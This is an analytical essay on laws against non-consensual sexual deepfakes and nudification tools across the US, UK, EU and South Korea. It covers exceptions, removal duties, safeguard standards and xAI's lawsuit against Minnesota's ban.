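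The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not apply if the person voluntarily exposed "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting. A man who fakes a sex scene with an actress could argue that the picture depicts her breasts, which she has exposed on film. The wording mostly supports the actress, who has the stronger argument that the picture depicts an invented body in a scene that never took place, so she has exposed none of it. Her argument is weaker if he starts with a real nude scene and changes only the background. A drafter could prevent his argument by limiting the exception to the same image, as the UK exemptions for sharing do. The *Sexual Offences Act 2003* exempts a photograph that someone has already shared publicly with the consent of the person shown, so the exemption for an older picture does not cover a new fake.

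### Whether a provider can check

Neither a typed request nor an uploaded photograph proves consent. A provider could ask the user for a live video and compare the face with the photograph. That would work fairly well for case 6, in which the user and the subject are the same person, but a recorded or synthetic video might fool the check. The provider would also have to collect face data from people who want intimate pictures of themselves, which is itself a risk.

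To verify consent for a picture of somebody other than the user, the provider would have to contact that person and confirm her identity, and even then it could not tell whether a violent partner was forcing her to agree. A ticked box labelled "I have permission" records only the user's claim. If the user types a name and uploads nothing, the provider may have no reliable image of the person's face for comparison.

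Under the EU recitals, an AI system intended to make intimate pictures of real people should come with means for "reliable collection and demonstration of consent". In the UK, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives the maker or supplier of an image generator a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent non-consensual use. A specialist service for adult performers could keep contracts and identity records. For a general-purpose chatbot, refusing all nude images of real people is much easier than checking for consent, but it means refusing some people who do consent.

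### Exceptions

The table shows the source of each exception. "Excuse" means that a UK defendant would have to prove a reasonable excuse. This defence applies to creating or requesting a fake and to the basic offence of sharing one.

| Exception | TAKE IT DOWN Act | US civil law of 2022 | Minnesota 2026 | EU AI Act | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public concern | Yes | Yes | No | No | Excuse |
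| Voluntary exposure | Yes | Yes, in part | No | No | Sharing only |
| News | Through public concern | Through public concern | No | No | Excuse |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | No | Not for images of adults | Excuse |
| Medicine | Yes | Yes | No | With consent, or in an emergency | Mostly excuse |
| Education | Yes | Medical only | No | No | Excuse |
| Art and satire | Through public concern | Through public concern | No | Unrealistic works only | Excuse |

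The federal criminal law has the longest list of exceptions. It also protects disclosures in court cases, reports of unlawful content, requests for help after receiving an unwanted image, and disclosures reasonably intended to assist the person shown. Another exception covers "a person who possesses or publishes a digital forgery of himself or herself". That protects someone like Elon Musk, who answered critics by posting a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, according to 3PB's *Grok around and find out. Or not*, although a bikini would not meet the federal threshold anyway. The exception is carelessly worded, because a man who publishes a fake of himself having sex with a colleague has published a forgery of himself and could claim it. A court should reject the claim because he has also published a forgery of her, but Congress could have avoided the problem by adding "and of nobody else".

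Minnesota's 2026 law exempts only tools that require skill, so it could cover a clinic's app that shows a patient how she might look after breast surgery. The EU recitals allow medical simulations with the patient's explicit consent and, in exceptional cases, allow medical professionals to use them when a patient cannot consent.

According to Cooley, the EU's ban on CSAM includes a defence for police work and safety testing, but its ban on intimate images of adults, which has applied since 2 December 2026, does not. A company that wants to check whether its model will undress real people in images would therefore be safest using the faces of staff who have explicitly agreed.

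The effect of an exception depends partly on who has to prove it. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the absence of public concern is an element of the offence, so the prosecutor must prove it. Colorado's law on intimate digital depictions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, puts the burden on the person who disclosed the image. It also provides that a claim of good faith does not limit the liability of whoever made the image.

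### A politician's caricature and a journalist's exposé

The drawn caricature in case 5 needs no exception because the realism tests already exclude it, but a photorealistic version would need one. Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools as scrutiny of Grok* recounts that Musk also posted a picture of Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, in a bikini. That picture is probably too mild to fall under any law in the table except Minnesota's.

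Suppose instead that an artist publishes a realistic nude of a prime minister to mock his claim to have nothing to hide. In the United States, the artist would argue that the picture involves a matter of public concern. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court defines this to include any matter of political or social concern to the community, however inappropriate or controversial the speech. The prosecutor could answer that the Act's test is whether "what is depicted" is of public concern, and that a politician's genitals are not. A court would have good reason to consider the picture's message as well, since the narrower reading would make political satire punishable. In the UK, the artist would have to persuade a court that satire is a reasonable excuse. If he made the picture with an AI system, the EU text would not exempt him, because its exception covers only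 unrealistic nudes.

When a journalist reproduces a fake to expose it, the report may be valuable even though the picture does fresh harm. The circulation of a sexual fake of a political candidate, for example, is plainly news. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the journalist can argue public concern, and perhaps that the article is a good-faith "reporting of unlawful content", although that phrase more naturally describes a complaint to the police or a platform. If the candidate asked for the story, the exception for assisting the person shown fits better. The EU ban does not apply, because reprinting an existing picture does not generate a new one.

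In the United States, a nude fake no longer meets the federal definition once the uncovered body parts are blurred. In the UK, a small blur makes no difference, and the exemption for pictures already in public circulation applies only if the candidate consented to the earlier sharing or the journalist reasonably believed they had. A British editor would need a reasonable excuse, and would have a stronger one after cropping the picture to the face, since few stories need to show more.

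### Intent to harm and proof of harm

The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires intended or actual harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational. UK law has moved away from such requirements. Its former "revenge porn" offence required an intention to cause distress, as the solicitor Holder explains, but the basic sharing offence that replaced it does not. The government first proposed an offence of creating fakes that also required an intention to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or a purpose of sexual gratification (Parallel Parliament, *Data (Use and Access) Bill*), but Parliament enacted one based on consent alone. Ministers insisted on keeping the reasonable-excuse defence and told the Lords that it was no "get-out clause", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Debate* (2025).

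An intent requirement protects people who publish without malice, such as satirists and journalists, and helps a US law survive court review. The Congressional Research Service lists demanding mental-state requirements among the features the Act shares with state laws that courts have upheld. But a requirement such as intent to harass also excludes people who act for money or amusement. Adding sexual gratification as an alternative purpose covers some of them, but may still miss someone who sells fakes to subscribers purely for money.

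Requiring proof of actual harm spares prosecutors from having to establish motive and ties the punishment to the injury that justifies the law. However, the victim may have to describe her therapy or her lost job in open court. The requirement also makes the offence depend on luck, since a woman who has not yet discovered a fake may have suffered no harm that a prosecutor can prove. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill the US Senate passed to expand civil claims, contains findings that could support presuming harm. They describe interference with victims' work and education, and a "silencing effect" that drives them offline.

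A presumption of harm would make less difference than it appears to, because almost any woman who learns of a realistic sexual fake of herself can truthfully testify to distress. The harm element therefore screens out few cases that reach a prosecutor. It also does little to protect satirists, since a mocked politician can be distressed too, and the public-concern element protects them far better.

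The most important mental state is the publisher's knowledge about consent. The 2022 civil law requires that the publisher knew the person depicted had not consented or recklessly disregarded that possibility. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images* explains that reckless disregard usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires that the publisher "knowingly publish" the forgery but does not specify whether the publisher must also know that the person depicted did not consent. US courts often presume that a criminal statute requires knowledge of the facts that make conduct wrongful, so a defendant has a good argument that the Act requires this knowledge.

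In the UK, sharing an intimate image without consent, and without a reasonable belief in consent, is an offence whatever the sharer's intent. The *Sexual Offences Act 2003* adds more serious offences for people who share an image to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or for sexual gratification. Where the aim is to humiliate, a mistaken belief that the person depicted consented is no defence. This structure suits sexual fakes well because it covers sellers who are indifferent to the harm, while punishing people who intend harm more heavily. A US legislature that copied it would give up the intent requirement that has helped similar laws survive legal challenges. To compensate, it would need a clear exception for matters of public concern and a firm requirement that the sharer knew about, or was reckless about, the lack of consent.

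## Banning publication, creation, possession or the supply of tools

After defining the image and the relevant consent, a drafter must choose which acts to ban. Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a clothed colleague to an app, receives a realistic nude of her, keeps the file and later posts it on a forum. He has created, possessed and published a fake, and a company has supplied the app that made it. A ban on publication applies only once other people can see the picture. Banning the app takes effect earlier, but it also restricts a tool that other customers may use lawfully.

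The table shows how four legal systems treat each act when the image is a realistic fake of an adult.

| Act | US federal law | England and Wales | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Crime | Crime | Member states must make it a crime by June 2027, with conditions | Crime |
| Creating without publishing | No specific offence | Crime | Fines for some users of AI systems; otherwise a matter for member states | Crime |
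| Possessing or viewing | No specific offence | No specific offence | A matter for member states | Crime |
| Supplying the tool | No specific offence | Crime | Fines | Not part of the 2024 reform |

### Publishing and threatening to publish

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a digital forgery through an online service, if the prosecutor also proves the elements on consent, harm and public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a minor. Threatening to publish a fake of an adult is a separate offence with a maximum of 18 months. The person must make the threat to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress, but doesn't have to publish anything.

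The Act does not define "publish". Posting a fake on an open forum clearly qualifies, but sending it to one friend is a harder case. Defamation law treats a statement made to one other person as published, and a court could adopt that meaning. A man who only shows colleagues a fake of a co-worker on his phone has probably not used an online service to publish it, although she may suffer just as much at work.

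Article 5 of Directive (EU) 2024/1385, the EU's law on violence against women, requires member states to criminalize certain conduct by June 2027. They must punish anyone who produces or alters material so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then makes it accessible to the public without that person's consent, if this is likely to cause the person serious harm. They must also punish threats to do this that are meant to coerce someone.

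The directive does not require member states to ban sending a fake to one person, because the fake is not then accessible to the public. The rule on manipulated material mentions sexual activity but not nudity, so it may not cover the edited photograph in case 1 if the woman is only standing undressed. The neighbouring rule on sharing intimate material mentions "the intimate parts of a person", but a court would have to decide whether intimate parts invented by software are hers. Member states can go further, because the directive sets only a minimum.

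A publication offence also misses some of what makes fakes easy to produce. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, 46 of whom were women, to "deepfake pornography". They found live manipulated images of only eight of the 50, all women. They found 22 members on "gateway" sites, which put a link to a nudification app next to a politician's biography or official portrait. A gateway page may contain no fake, in which case its owner has published nothing illegal under these laws, even though the page encourages visitors to make one.

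### The 48-hour removal duty

Because convicting the person who posted a fake does not remove it, the TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires platforms that mainly host their users' content to take such images down on request. This requirement has applied since May 2026. The person shown, or someone acting for them, can send the platform a signed request that identifies the picture, gives contact details and states a good-faith belief that the person shown did not consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can penalise a platform that does not reasonably comply.

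Removal on request helps victims in a way that prosecution cannot, because it doesn't require identifying who posted the image or proving intent. But each request covers only copies of a particular file. Someone who still has access to the app used to make the image can generate a slightly different one, and the victim then has to find it and file another request.

Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, object that the duty lacks safeguards against false notices. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a US organisation that campaigns against NCII and supported the criminal offence, raised the same objection. The platform's incentives favour removal because it risks a federal penalty if it wrongly leaves a picture up, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful picture in good faith. The person who posted the picture has no statutory right to contest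 the removal.

US copyright law also has a system of removal on request, but it is more balanced than the TAKE IT DOWN Act because it has two rules the Act lacks. Someone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a takedown notice can be liable for damages, and the person who posted the material can send a counter-notice asking the platform to restore it.

The removal duty is also broader than the crime. A prosecutor must prove that a picture is not a matter of public concern, but a removal request does not have to address the point. A platform asked to remove an artist's photorealistic nude mocking a prime minister therefore cannot rely on the public-concern element. The duty may even cover the drawn caricature in case 5, because the realism test is part of the definition of a digital forgery, whereas the removal duty refers to any "intimate visual depiction" of an identifiable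 person. A platform could argue that a drawing does not depict the politician's actual body, but it would have to decide within two days and bear the risk of being wrong.

A moderator can usually see at a glance whether a picture contains nudity, so false notices are a poor way to suppress ordinary political speech. Consent is much harder to check, so the people most at risk from false notices are probably those who publish lawful sexual material, such as adult performers. A rival or former partner could impersonate them or lie in the notice.

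Congress could punish knowingly false removal requests and require platforms to review contested removals while the picture stays down. Neither change would slow the removal of a real victim's picture. This would be a better remedy than copying the whole copyright system, because a counter-notice could put a victim's picture back online and give her details to the man who posted it.

Shultz and colleagues note that the United Kingdom has also adopted a 48-hour removal rule for AI-generated intimate images, whereas EU law sets no fixed deadline. They object more broadly that EU law acts after the harm, relies on victims to find and report the images, and imposes its strictest duties only on the largest platforms. A deadline would resolve none of these problems, and most of the material they found was on small, often offshore sites that may ignore one.

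### Suing over a fake

A victim may also want money or a court order. Under the 2022 federal civil law, she can recover either her actual losses or a fixed $150,000. Congress wrote that law for authentic images, and it is unclear how far it covers fakes. The law protects an individual "whose body appears in whole or in part" in the picture. A face swap, such as case 2, shows the woman's real face, which is part of her body. In case 1, most of the original photograph may survive, including her face and arms. Her claim is weakest in case 3, where a generator composed the whole picture from her name. She could argue that an image can depict a body without recording it, but a defendant could respond that Congress expressly named digital forgeries in the TAKE IT DOWN Act three years later.

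The DEFIANCE Act would amend the 2022 federal civil law to cover digital forgeries explicitly. It would also let victims sue people who made or possessed a forgery and intended to disclose it, so victims would not always have to wait for publication. The Senate passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the House. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives victims no right to sue, so until Congress changes the 2022 law, they must rely on its uncertain wording or on state law.

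### Creating and requesting a fake

Since February 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to intentionally create a purported intimate image of an adult without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent, even if the image is never published. A man who makes such an image and keeps it on his laptop has committed the offence, and the prosecutor doesn't have to show that he planned to share it.

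The separate offence of requesting a fake covers customers. Someone who pays a stranger on a forum to turn a photograph into a fake nude has arguably created nothing, and the stranger may be anonymous or abroad. The requesting offence lets police act against the customer without finding the maker. It overlaps with the creation offence when someone types a request into an automated tool, since that person can reasonably be said to create the output.

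A creation offence also removes some difficult arguments about publication, such as whether sending an image to one person is enough and whether the person who made it also leaked it. But to prove creation, the police need evidence from a private device or a service's logs. Many victims will never learn that a fake exists, and most known cases will still begin with a picture that someone has shared.

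### The objection that private creation harms nobody

Suppose the man keeps the nude of his colleague on an encrypted drive, shows it to nobody and deletes it a week later. She never finds out. He could argue that this is no worse than imagining her naked, and that the state should not punish a fantasy because he used a computer. The New Hampshire Supreme Court's ruling on morphed images and Keren-Paz's position on civil liability both partly support him.

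One reply is that a file, unlike a thought, can leak. The man may share it when he is drunk or angry, or a thief may take it from his phone. If he used an online app, its operator may have kept both the photograph and the result. But a ban justified by this risk punishes every maker for what some of them will do. US courts distrust that kind of argument, and a legislature that accepts it should be able to say roughly how often private fakes leak. The argument is also much weaker for someone who runs a model on a computer with no network connection.

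Another reply is that making the picture is itself a wrong, because he has used her likeness sexually against her will. This explains why most people would be outraged to discover such a picture even with proof that nobody else had seen it. We already accept that a hidden camera in a changing room wrongs a woman who never learns of it, although the camera records her actual body and the fake does not. Taken alone, the argument also applies to a man who makes a skilful pencil drawing of his colleague naked, since he has used her likeness in the same way. UK law exempts the drawing because it does not appear to be a photograph. That exemption is hard to explain if the private use is itself the wrong, but it makes sense if the concern is what would happen when others saw the picture.

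The best justification is probably practical and combines both replies. A realistic fake can do serious damage within minutes of leaving the maker's device, and no later remedy fully reverses it. The maker loses little from a ban on making it, because he can still draw the person, write about her or generate a picture of someone who does not exist. Those alternatives make a creation ban easier to accept than a ban on invented images. They don't help a satirist who needs a particular politician's face, so a creation offence needs an exception such as the UK's reasonable excuse.

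An American legislature would have more trouble defending a creation offence, because the rulings that upheld state laws on non-consensual intimate imagery concerned people who had disclosed images. An offence limited to makers who intend to publish would be much easier to defend, but prosecutors may struggle to prove that intent.

### Possessing and viewing

South Korea went further in September 2024, after reports that members of Telegram groups were sharing sexual fakes of students, teachers and soldiers. The National Assembly made it a crime to possess, buy, store or view such a fake, punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won. It also removed the requirement that the maker intended to distribute the image, and raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing one from five years to seven.

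Publication and possession offences cover people whom a creation ban misses. In a large chat group, one member may make a fake, another may post it and thousands may view it. Those who make and post fakes compete for the viewers' attention, and some viewers pay. A possession offence also lets the police act when they find a collection but cannot tell who made it.

Korean legislators disagreed about whether the offence should state that the viewer acted "knowingly". They dropped the word from the final version because they feared that defendants would deny knowing that an image was fake. General criminal law in Korea still requires intent, so someone who comes across a fake by accident should not be guilty. The mental state required for a viewing offence matters because some messaging apps download pictures automatically, and a viewer often cannot tell whether a realistic nude is fake, let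 alone whether the woman agreed to it.

Possession offences need exceptions that other offences do not. A victim may keep copies as evidence, a friend may save one to show the victim, and a moderator has to look at a picture to remove it. Possession offences also give the police a reason to search private devices for pictures that may never have been shared. In the United States, a possession ban would also have to be reconciled with *Stanley v. Georgia*, which held that the state cannot criminalise the mere possession of obscene films at home. The Supreme Court has made an exception to that ruling only for images of actual children.

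The definition in the Korean law may also leave a gap. It covers editing, synthesising or processing a photograph, video or recording of a person, so it is closer to a derivation-based definition than the UK's. It may not clearly cover a nude generated from a name alone. The severity of the penalties would then depend on how the image was made, which a viewer cannot know.

### UK offences for the makers of tools

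Each of these laws acts on one user at a time, but one app can serve a very large number of users. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the EU ban, argues that victims were previously "left to seek a remedy" and that the law is now "stopping it at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

England and Wales chose to use criminal law against intimate image generators. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), guidance for the police published on 15 October, places the new offences in sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. It says they cover "nudification tools", including tools that create or share fake intimate images. The guidance is non-statutory, so a court has to decide from the Act itself what a generator is.

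The defence of having taken all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use matters most to companies whose tools also have lawful uses. A company that sells a general image editor can claim to have tried to prevent such use if it kept records of what it tested and blocked, but the owner of an app advertised for undressing strangers can hardly do so. The word "all" makes the defence demanding, because a prosecutor could point to any affordable filter that a competitor used and the defendant did not.

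Supply offences cannot stop people from using a model they have already downloaded, even if its maker is imprisoned, so the UK still needs its offence of creating a fake.

### How the EU came to ban tools

The EU put its tool ban into the AI Act, which mainly treats AI systems as products. Spain proposed the addition early in 2026, while governments were negotiating a bill to simplify the Act and postpone some of its deadlines. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows that governments disagreed about whether the ban belonged in the Act.

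Belgium supported the aim because it wanted protection before harm occurred. It did not want the proposal to delay the bill, however, and was waiting for the Council's lawyers to advise on including it. Finland opposed adding new prohibited practices because companies needed to know the rules well before August. Slovenia supported Spain but warned against duplicating existing EU law. Ireland wanted to ban systems that "enable" the generation of non-consensual intimate content, and asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences.

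Ireland had reason to worry, because the verb it used, "enable", covers almost any capable image generator without filters, and even an ordinary photo editor in skilled hands. The final text avoids this result by setting conditions on when a provider is liable. In response to the other complaints, it gave companies until 2 December to adapt, and its recitals allow criminal prosecutions to continue alongside the ban but require states not to punish the same conduct twice.

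### The EU's three routes to liability

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) sets out the ban's operative wording. A provider may not place a system on the EU market or put it into service if its intended purpose is to generate the prohibited material. A provider is also liable if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training or features, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer, meaning a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, may not use one to produce the material.

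The rule on intended purpose covers an app that advertises undressing photographs of other people. It applies less clearly to an identical app whose terms tell customers to upload only pictures of themselves. The rule prohibits only non-consensual material, so the owner could say he intended only consensual pictures. Under the recitals, a system intended for intimate pictures of real people should have a reliable way of collecting consent. Without one, the owner would probably be liable anyway for inadequate safeguards, because customers will foreseeably upload pictures of colleagues and former partners.

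The safeguards route matters most for general-purpose chatbots and image generators. It applies only if the outcome is reproducible, which excludes a single result that nobody can obtain again, and possible "without requiring significant technical modification". Rewording a request is not a technical modification, so a company cannot blame users for finding a phrase that its filter missed. Retraining a model to remove its refusals surely is one. Adapting a generator to depict one woman, using a few photographs of her, is harder to classify, and the answer may depend on whether the provider offers that feature or the user needs other software.

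The third route depends on the user's purpose. The European Union's recitals exclude accidental results, as well as lawful uses of a system whose provider should have installed better safeguards. A designer who uses a badly protected generator to illustrate a travel brochure is therefore not liable for the provider's failure. A man who bypasses a good filter to make a nude image of his colleague has the prohibited purpose, even though the system is lawful.

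A man who makes a sexual fake with an app at home, for himself, may escape the AI Act's ban on use, because the Act's general definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system in a personal, non-professional activity. A regulator could argue that producing a sexual fake of someone else is not purely personal, particularly if he publishes it. If that argument fails, the ban would cover studios, websites and paid forgers but not the most common kind of perpetrator. Only national criminal law would then apply to him, and the directive may not require that law to cover a fake he never publishes.

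### What counts as an adequate safeguard

The European Union's recitals suggest measures for different stages of a system's life. A provider can clean its training data, train the model to refuse, check requests, filter the generated images, restrict who uses certain features, detect abuse and respond to reports. The law does not prescribe any particular combination. It also does not stop a company from developing the ability to make such images, because the ban begins when the company puts the system on the market or into service.

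Under the recitals, adequate measures must align with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the prohibited output. The provider must consider misuse that it knows of or can reasonably foresee, including attempts to bypass its measures, and must correct problems that people report. A provider that keeps control of its system through a website or platform may also have to track and report misuse.

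These words give a company some guidance but no numerical threshold. The recital accepts a sufficient reduction, but the article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the outcome, and the article takes priority if they conflict. A chatbot that refuses 99 of every 100 attempts to undress a photograph could still produce many such images, because a persistent user can try again and a popular service might receive a million attempts. A better measure than the refusal rate might be how much effort a determined but unskilled user needs to get one prohibited picture. A provider would then have to test repeated and reworded requests as well as obvious ones.

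The standard also changes over time because it refers to the state of the art. A filter that was adequate in 2026 may be inadequate in 2028 if competitors have found a better one. This is sensible for a harm that evolves with the technology, but it could favour large companies that can afford constant testing. The requirement that measures be reasonable for the specific system gives smaller providers some protection.

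The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on how the bans apply, with comments open until 8 January 2027. The ban therefore took effect before these guidelines were final. They complement existing guidelines on the Act's other prohibited practices, which the Commission acknowledges are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a provider that follows the final guidelines will have a good argument that it complies, but the Court could still disagree.

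### General-purpose and open models

The ban covers general image generators and chatbots as well as dedicated nudification apps. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, explains that for a general tool the ban applies to the part of the system that generates the prohibited content, so a chatbot that fails the test need not disappear altogether. Under the European Union's recitals, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises a system if the same company or group also developed the general-purpose model it uses. A national authority supervises a small app that uses another developer's model.

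Openly downloadable models are harder to control because the developer cannot add a filter to copies that people already have. AlgorithmWatch, a European civil-society group, warned that making developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse open research and leave the market to a few dominant companies. Köver reports that the new rules take account of this concern by making anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, responsible for the result, which counts as a new system. Under the recitals, the developer's release strategy also affects which corrections are considered reasonable.

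That division is fair if the original model had safeguards to remove, but often it has none. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, describes a European watchdog's tests of tools from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Seven of nine leading image tools would undress a woman in response to a plain request, and only 3 percent of the tools had any moderation. Anyone can get this result by asking for it, so it is foreseeable and reproducible, and the people who offer such tools in the EU cannot blame a later modifier.

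A developer who uploads only a model's files may have a different defence, which is that he has not supplied an AI system. The ban applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as an interface. The recitals' mention of open-source releases suggests that legislators did not intend to allow this defence, and the Act's general exemption for open-source software does not extend to prohibited practices. Drafters elsewhere would still do better to name models expressly.

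Intermediaries create a similar gap. "Placing on the market" means making a system available in the EU for the first time, which fits a provider better than a site that later hosts a copy or links to an app. Shultz and colleagues want regulators to apply the ban to gateway sites and misused open models, and want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to have separate duties. Those duties could be more effective than pursuing every developer, since a nudification business needs customers to find it and pay. But hosts and payment companies would have to judge which tools are lawful, and a cautious company might drop a legitimate service for adult performers rather than investigate it.

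The fines may deter small operators less than the stated maximum suggests. That maximum is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky points out that for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A nudification app with annual sales of €2 million therefore faces a fine of at most €140,000, which its owner might treat as a business cost unless the authorities also take the app off the market or prosecutors charge the owner personally. The UK's criminal offence has an advantage here, although it too depends on the police finding someone they can reach.

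Minnesota's 2026 law combines parts of both approaches, but it has no defence for reasonable safeguards.

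## The court challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban

xAI has made the lack of a safeguards defence one of its main complaints in *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, its lawsuit against Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison. Minnesota was the first US state to outlaw nudification tools, and Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology*, describe the suit as a possible test of how far states can constitutionally regulate AI. Two courts have decided whether Minnesota may enforce the law in the meantime, but neither has ruled on whether it is constitutional.

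### What prompted the law and whom it makes liable

In February 2026, three women told a Minnesota House committee that a man they knew and trusted had turned ordinary photographs of them into realistic pornography. The Minnesota Attorney General recounts their testimony in the state's main court brief. Jessica Guistolise said he had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account and had made such images of more than 80 other women. Because she does not know where the images are, she expects to have to tell future employers about them. Megan Hurley, who had never taken a nude picture of herself, missed two months of work and went into debt while recovering and helping to notify the other women.

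Their case shows why a legislature might prefer to ban the tool. A law against sharing fakes is of little use to a woman who cannot find out whether anyone has shared fakes of her. RAINN, an organisation that campaigns against sexual violence, also told legislators that more than half of victims do not know who targeted them. It cited a study in which fewer than half of nudification apps asked about consent.

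The House passed the bill 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk's challenge of Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The governor signed it on 7 May, and it took effect on 1 August.

The law bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting people access, download or use it to nudify a picture of an identifiable individual. It does not apply to the person who types the request. The state can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue for damages. The law exempts work in which a human creator makes a "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment", such as retouching a photograph by hand. In its complaint, xAI calls the law a strict-liability rule, because a provider can be liable whether or not it knew about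 the image or intended it.

### The rulings so far

xAI filed its complaint in Minnesota's federal district court on 27 July 2026, as case 26-cv-3425. Two days later it asked for an emergency order to stop enforcement before the law took effect. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. He agreed to consider a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement for the rest of the case, on a faster schedule than usual.

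The US Justice Department filed a statement the day before the hearing on 19 August. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department took no position on the injunction but argued that Minnesota's law reaches further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. Minnesota then asked the court to dismiss the case.

Judge Frank denied the injunction on 4 September. He found that the delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply" in the state's favour. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment (AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*), but he called the constitutional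 issues "complex" (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). xAI appealed the same day, and Judge Frank then refused to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, 2026).

On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, suspended the ban by granting xAI an injunction for the duration of the appeal. According to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. By early December there were no public reports of a decision on the appeal itself.

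The order is encouraging for xAI, because courts normally consider an appeal's chances before granting such relief. It does not show which argument persuaded the judges, or whether they only disagreed with Judge Frank about the delay. In February, the same court had let Minnesota keep enforcing its election deepfake law because the challenger had waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). xAI's delay was much shorter.

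It is also unclear how much the order protects anyone other than xAI. News reports describe the whole law as on hold, but xAI had asked Judge Frank only to bar enforcement against xAI. Because the attorney general is the only defendant, the order would not ordinarily stop a victim from suing a provider for damages.

### How Grok changed in Minnesota

xAI altered its product before any court had ruled on the injunction. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that xAI said it had disabled nudification for users in the state and added Minnesota-specific restrictions to Grok Imagine, its image tool. The company also reported that its moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota had increased by more than 10 percent.

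xAI's own rules already prohibited nudifying real people. Some of the extra moderation may therefore have affected requests that the company would otherwise have allowed, such as swimwear edits, and refusals of that kind would support its claim that the law suppresses lawful speech. But the figure does not separate those requests from attempts to undress a stranger, which the old filters might have missed.

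The changes also helped the state, because a company that can switch off one feature in one state has a harder time proving irreparable harm. The state argued that the law is narrow because xAI can comply without withdrawing the whole tool. Smaller operators may not have complied at all. FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law* found that some apps were still making explicit images after the law took effect.

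### Whether an image tool is speech or conduct

Minnesota's first defence is that its law does not regulate speech, only whether a tool may have a certain feature and whether people may offer that tool to others. The Minnesota Attorney General relies on *Green v. Department of Justice*, a 2024 ruling that upheld a federal ban on trafficking in tools that defeat copyright locks. The court compared selling such tools to selling lock picks for breaking into bookshops. The state also notes that xAI itself calls Grok Imagine a "tool" and a "product".

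The comparison with lock picks is limited because Minnesota's law depends on what the finished picture shows. A lock pick works the same way whatever books are in the shop, and the copyright law applies whatever a locked film is about. Under Minnesota's law, the same editing feature is lawful when it changes the colour of a coat and unlawful when it removes the clothes underneath. The law is closer to a rule that lets a company sell printing presses as long as nobody can print a particular kind of picture on them. The Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* also makes it risky for a state to rely on the argument that its law targets conduct rather than speech.

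The state's argument that xAI has no speech of its own at stake is stronger. In its complaint, xAI describes Grok's output as images that users create, and a company does not obviously express anything when its software carries out a user's request. xAI cites cases in which the Supreme Court protected the means of speaking, including a 1983 ruling against a tax on newspapers' ink and paper. The state responds that the newspaper in that case was itself a speaker.

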